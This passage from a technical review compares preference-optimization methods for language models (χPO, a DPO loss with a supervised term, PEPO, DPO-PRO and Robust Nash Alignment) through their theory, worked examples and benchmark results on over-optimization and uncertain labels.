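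However, the fitted reward could just as easily favour the right rare response, and DPO would then earn nearly 1. Averaged over the two cases, both methods earn about 0.5. In this example, χPO's caution protects against the bad case without improving the average.

The experiment compared the two losses on Reddit summaries, using a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. The table gives win rates against a baseline, judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three training runs.

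| Passes through the data | χPO, β = 0.05 | DPO, β = 0.05 | χPO, β = 0.005 | DPO, β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With one pass at β = 0.05, a standard setup for DPO, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. χPO does better when developers train for longer or set β too low. It does not eliminate over-optimization, since it also lost about eight points between the second and fourth passes at β = 0.05.

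The penalty also holds back good policies that differ from the reference. The best β depends on the coverage coefficient C of the policy one hopes to match, which nobody knows in advance. When β is chosen without knowing C, the guaranteed bound on the error grows in proportion to C instead of √C, which makes it about three times as large at C = 10.

The penalty also does not depend on the labels. If the reference policy gives the responses in two pairs the same probabilities, both pairs get the same penalty, even if 1,000 annotators split evenly over one pair and only one annotator judged the other.

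### Adding a supervised term

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) imagines an opponent who chooses the reward function. The opponent wants the policy to score badly but is penalized if the reward function fits the labels poorly. The best policy is the one that scores highest against the opponent's choice. Since comparisons show only differences between rewards, the paper measures the policy's reward relative to that of a baseline policy, usually the distribution of chosen responses.

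If the policy and the opponent can swap their order of play without changing the result, the opponent moves first, and the best reply to each reward function is the exact formula behind DPO. Substituting that formula gives

L = −ln σ(ρ) − ηβ ln π_θ(chosen|x)

The second term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, weighted by η. Some earlier methods combined a supervised term with preference training, but Liu and colleagues show that it can act as a form of pessimism. The term also solves the three-response example from Xu and colleagues, in which DPO could move 90% of the probability to a response nobody had judged. The loss is now lowest when the preferred response has all the probability.

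The supervised term has a useful side effect when many people judge the same pair. If 60% choose the long necklace answer, DPO at β = 0.1 multiplies that answer's odds by 58. The supervised term alone is lowest when the policy gives the long answer 60% of the time, so it pulls the policy back toward the vote. But with a single label, it pulls the policy toward the chosen response without limit, even if the annotator misclicked.

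Liu and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee, but swapping the order of play requires the set of possible reward functions to meet a convexity condition. Huang and colleagues object that large language models do not meet such conditions. They prove that the method loses its guarantee without convexity, and that it too fails on their four-response example.

### Responses from another model

χPO measures coverage by the reference policy's probabilities, which is correct only if the reference policy wrote the training responses. Developers often use responses from other models instead. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not available to outsiders.

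Barla and colleagues ran a simulation with three responses, in which the best response made up 93% of the training data but had a probability of only 0.00025 under the reference policy. A policy that always gives this response has a true coverage coefficient of about 1.1, but χPO's formula gives 4,000. χPO therefore treated the response with the most data as the most uncertain and settled on a worse one.

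They raise the same objection to the supervised term, because the data must cover its baseline policy. The objection seems weaker there, since computing the term requires only samples from the baseline, and the dataset's chosen responses are such samples.

### PEPO

Barla and colleagues' own method, Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO), estimates uncertainty from disagreement among policies and does not need to know which model wrote the responses. It has three steps:

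1. Divide the preference pairs into L separate subsets of equal size.
2. Train one policy on each subset, using the DPO loss with a small positive offset added to the margin.
3. For each response, take the lowest probability that any of the policies gives it, then rescale these minimums to add up to 1.

The full version includes a correction before the third step that gives the policies' implicit rewards a common zero point. The next table omits this correction and uses three policies and three responses.

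| Response | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Average | Minimum | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% | 70% |
| Disputed | 60% | 55% | 10% | 42% | 10% | 20% |
| Unpopular | 5% | 10% | 55% | 23% | 5% | 10% |

The disputed response has the highest average, but PEPO favours the one on which the policies agree.

The members of an ordinary ensemble can all fit the same single label and so agree despite having little data. PEPO avoids this by training its policies on separate subsets, so only one policy learns from that label. But if 1,000 labels are split evenly between two responses, and each subset has the same even split, all the policies learn that split and taking the minimum changes little. PEPO therefore responds to scarce data but not to inherent ambiguity.

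However, PEPO limits increases in a response's probability more than decreases. Suppose two responses each start at 10%, and training on a single label moves one policy to 18% for the chosen response and 2% for the rejected one, while the other policies stay the same. PEPO takes the lowest probability that any policy gives each response, which is 10% for the chosen one and 2% for the rejected one, or 10.9% and 2.2% after rescaling. This removes most of the increase but keeps nearly all of the decrease, so a doubtful label can still greatly reduce the probability of a good response.

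In the theory, the offset also depends on the amount of data. It lowers a response's observed share of wins as if two more annotators had voted against it. If the response won 3 of 4 votes, the adjusted share is 3 of 6 and the offset is 1.10. If it won 500 of 1,000, the offset is only 0.004. In the experiments, Barla and colleagues used a constant 0.1 for every pair and found that its value made little difference, so most of the method's effect comes from taking the minimum.

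#### Drawing a response

The rescaling in the third step requires a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute. Rejection sampling avoids this sum. The program samples a complete response from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the response's minimum probability across the policies divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. If policy 1 in the table produces the disputed response, the chance of acceptance is 10/60, or 17%. The program always accepts either of the other two responses from policy 1.

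For real answers, the policies' probabilities diverge during training, and the program rejects almost every attempt. Generating and judging answers to a benchmark of 805 prompts took about 80 hours on one A100 graphics processor, even with a limit of about 16 attempts per answer. Barla and colleagues therefore used a token-level version for their main experiments. It takes the policies' minimum probability for each possible next token and rescales these minimums over the vocabulary, which cut the time to about 1.25 hours. They prove that this version is even more pessimistic than the original.

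They also tried rejection sampling with the average probability minus 0.1 standard deviations in place of the minimum. This variant had a higher win rate than the token-level version but was slower. Its proof requires multiplying the standard deviation by √(L − 1), which is 1.41 for three policies. With a multiplier of 0.1, the disputed response in the table would again be the most common, at 41%. Part of PEPO's advantage may therefore come from combining several policies rather than from pessimism.

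#### Results on AlpacaEval 2

Barla and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback and compared each model's answers on AlpacaEval 2 with those of its starting model, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as judge. DPO's win rate rose over the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off when the ensemble was large enough (three policies for Llama and two for the 7-billion-parameter models). Stopping DPO at its lowest held-out loss did not help, because higher losses tended to go with better win rates.

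The next table gives each method's win rate at its best epoch.

| Starting model | PEPO, token-level | χPO | DPO with supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

PEPO's lead over χPO is about 2.5 standard errors for both models if the errors are independent. But the standard errors cover only the variation between prompts, because all the runs used one random seed. The researchers also picked the best epoch on the same benchmark, which inflates every method's score.

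The comparison with the supervised term is less fair. Liu and colleagues imitated only the chosen responses, whereas Barla and colleagues applied the term to both chosen and rejected responses to estimate the data distribution, so we can't tell from the 69.7% and 72.4% how well the usual version would have done.

#### Limits of the proof and the method

PEPO's single-policy guarantee covers only finite tables, in which every prompt and response has its own entry and the policy learns nothing about one entry from another. The number of comparisons it requires grows with the number of prompts times the square of the number of responses. There are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so this number is too large for the guarantee to be useful for a real language model. χPO's guarantee applies to general models, but it requires the reference policy to have generated the data. Barla and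 colleagues leave combining the two guarantees as an open problem.

The proof also requires more policies than the experiments used. With one prompt, 20 responses and 95% confidence, it requires 32, but three worked best in a simulation with 20 responses. With three policies, the proof allows up to a 42% chance that all of them overestimate a given preference probability. More policies would lower that chance, but each would learn from less data. The 7-billion-parameter models performed worse when the researchers used more than two policies.

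PEPO produces several policies rather than a single model. They share one frozen network and differ only in small LoRA adapters, so they take little extra memory, but generating each answer requires running all of them. Developers also cannot pass the result on to another training stage, which rules PEPO out for recipes such as Olmo 3's, in which reinforcement learning follows DPO. Barla and colleagues recommend using PEPO as the last stage of training and suggest that strong disagreement among the policies could one day prompt a model to answer "I do not know."

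### DPO-PRO

Distributionally robust optimization chooses the policy with the lowest loss under the worst distribution in a plausible set. Applied to the whole dataset, it guards against changes in the prompts and responses as well as errors in the preferences. This broad protection can make training slow and overly cautious. *DPO-PRO* (2025) guards only against errors in the preference probabilities. Its loss is equivalent to the DPO loss plus a penalty for confidence when the preference signal is weak.

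A simple interval illustrates the principle. Suppose the preference probability could be up to ε above or below its estimate p. When the margin ρ is positive, the worst case is p − ε, and when it is negative, the worst case is p + ε. The worst-case loss is therefore

−p ln σ(ρ) − (1 − p) ln σ(−ρ) + ε|ρ|

The last term penalizes confidence in either direction. With p = 0.6, the best margin is 0.405 at ε = 0, 0.20 at ε = 0.05 and 0 at ε = 0.1. With a single label (p = 1) and ε = 0.1, it is 2.20, the same as for a soft label of 90%. Unlike the additive, multiplicative and summed penalties, this method limits the margin on a pair with only one label.

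The width of the interval determines which kind of uncertainty the method addresses. If ε shrinks as labels accumulate, it represents scarce data, and a well-established 60–40 preference keeps its full margin. If ε stays at 0.1, a 60–40 majority has no effect on the policy, even after a million votes. That might suit a developer who expects the user population to change, but it discards a real preference if the population stays the same.

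*DPO-PRO* reports that its method is more robust to noisy preferences than existing DPO variants on standard benchmarks and a public-health task. The method adds almost no computation, so its main drawback is that it learns less from preferences that are real but slight.

### Robust Nash Alignment

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, do without a reward function. They work with a table that gives, for each pair of responses, the probability that people prefer one to the other. Such a table can contain cycles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, and which no single reward can represent. Earlier work on Nash learning looks for a policy that no rival policy can beat more than half the time, apart from KL penalties. Robust Nash Alignment also lets an adversary choose the table from a plausible set:

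maximise over policies: the lowest win rate against any rival under any plausible table

The set contains every table whose KL divergence from the estimated one, summed over all pairs of responses, is below a chosen radius.

Suppose 24 of 40 annotators chose the long necklace answer. The estimate is 60%, and a radius of about 0.046 allows any value between 45% and 74%, roughly the 95% range for 40 votes. Without a KL penalty, ordinary Nash learning always gives the long answer. The robust policy gives it 83% of the time and the short one 17%, which guarantees a win rate of at least 45.9% against either answer. Always giving the long answer guarantees only 45%. If the true share is 60%, this caution lowers the win rate against a policy that always gives the long answer from 50% to 48.3%.

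In this example, the policy mixes the two answers because the data are scarce, not because 40% of people prefer the short one. With 1,000 votes at the same 60–40 split, the plausible range would exclude 50%, and the robust policy would always give the long answer. The minority therefore benefits only while the developers are unsure which answer the majority prefers. Developers could also choose a larger radius to allow for future users with different tastes, as Ahmed and colleagues suggest.

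The radius limits the total divergence regardless of how many labels each comparison has. An adversary can therefore change a comparison with 1,000 labels as easily as one with the same estimate and only one label. To protect against errors in the one-label comparison, developers need a large radius, which also makes the policy cautious about the comparison with 1,000 labels.

Coverage is also harder to guarantee without a reward. Huang and colleagues prove that no method has a single-policy guarantee for general preference tables. Even when the data cover a best policy well, they may not show whether some rarely seen response would beat it. With a single reward, comparisons with other responses would help answer that question.

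#### Solving the game

The exact problem is computationally hard, so Ahmed and colleagues solve an approximation with four players: the policy, its rival, the adversary who changes the table, and a penalty for exceeding the radius. They prove that their algorithm converges, but under their general conditions the approximation can miss the exact worst-case value by at least radius/(4τ), where τ is the strength of the KL penalty. Their simulations use a radius of 0.2 and τ = 0.05, which makes radius/(4τ) equal to 1, the entire range of a win rate. A stricter condition removes this term. They acknowledge that none of their experiments verify the guarantees.

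In the simulations, three responses formed a cycle in which one response beat another by only 1.5 to 4 percentage points. Robust training improved the worst-case value in all 60 such cases when the test radius matched the training radius, with an average gain of 0.016 at a radius of 0.1, 0.031 at 0.2 and 0.049 at 0.4. But too large a training radius did harm when the real error was small. At a test radius of 0.05, the policy trained with a radius of 0.4 was worse than ordinary Nash learning in all 60 cases.

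The second experiment came closer to real disagreement. Ahmed and colleagues simulated three groups of annotators, who preferred detailed, concise or balanced continuations of film reviews, and then varied the groups' shares of the population. With a training radius of 0.01, the robust policy beat the ordinary Nash policy in 98.6% of populations close to an even mix and in 84.4% when the shares could vary widely. A larger training radius did not help. A win of 50.1% counts the same as a win of 90% in these figures, so they don't show how much any group gained. All three groups also still get the same compromise policy.

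Finally, the researchers used a sampled approximation of the algorithm to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarise Reddit posts. Three language models not used in training compared its summaries with those from ordinary Nash learning. Testing two training radii gave six comparisons. The robust model won five, with 57.7% to 73.2% of the judgements, and effectively tied the sixth, with 49.2%. The judges' preferences differed from those used in training, so the result suggests some protection against a change of evaluator. These experiments did not compare the method with DPO.
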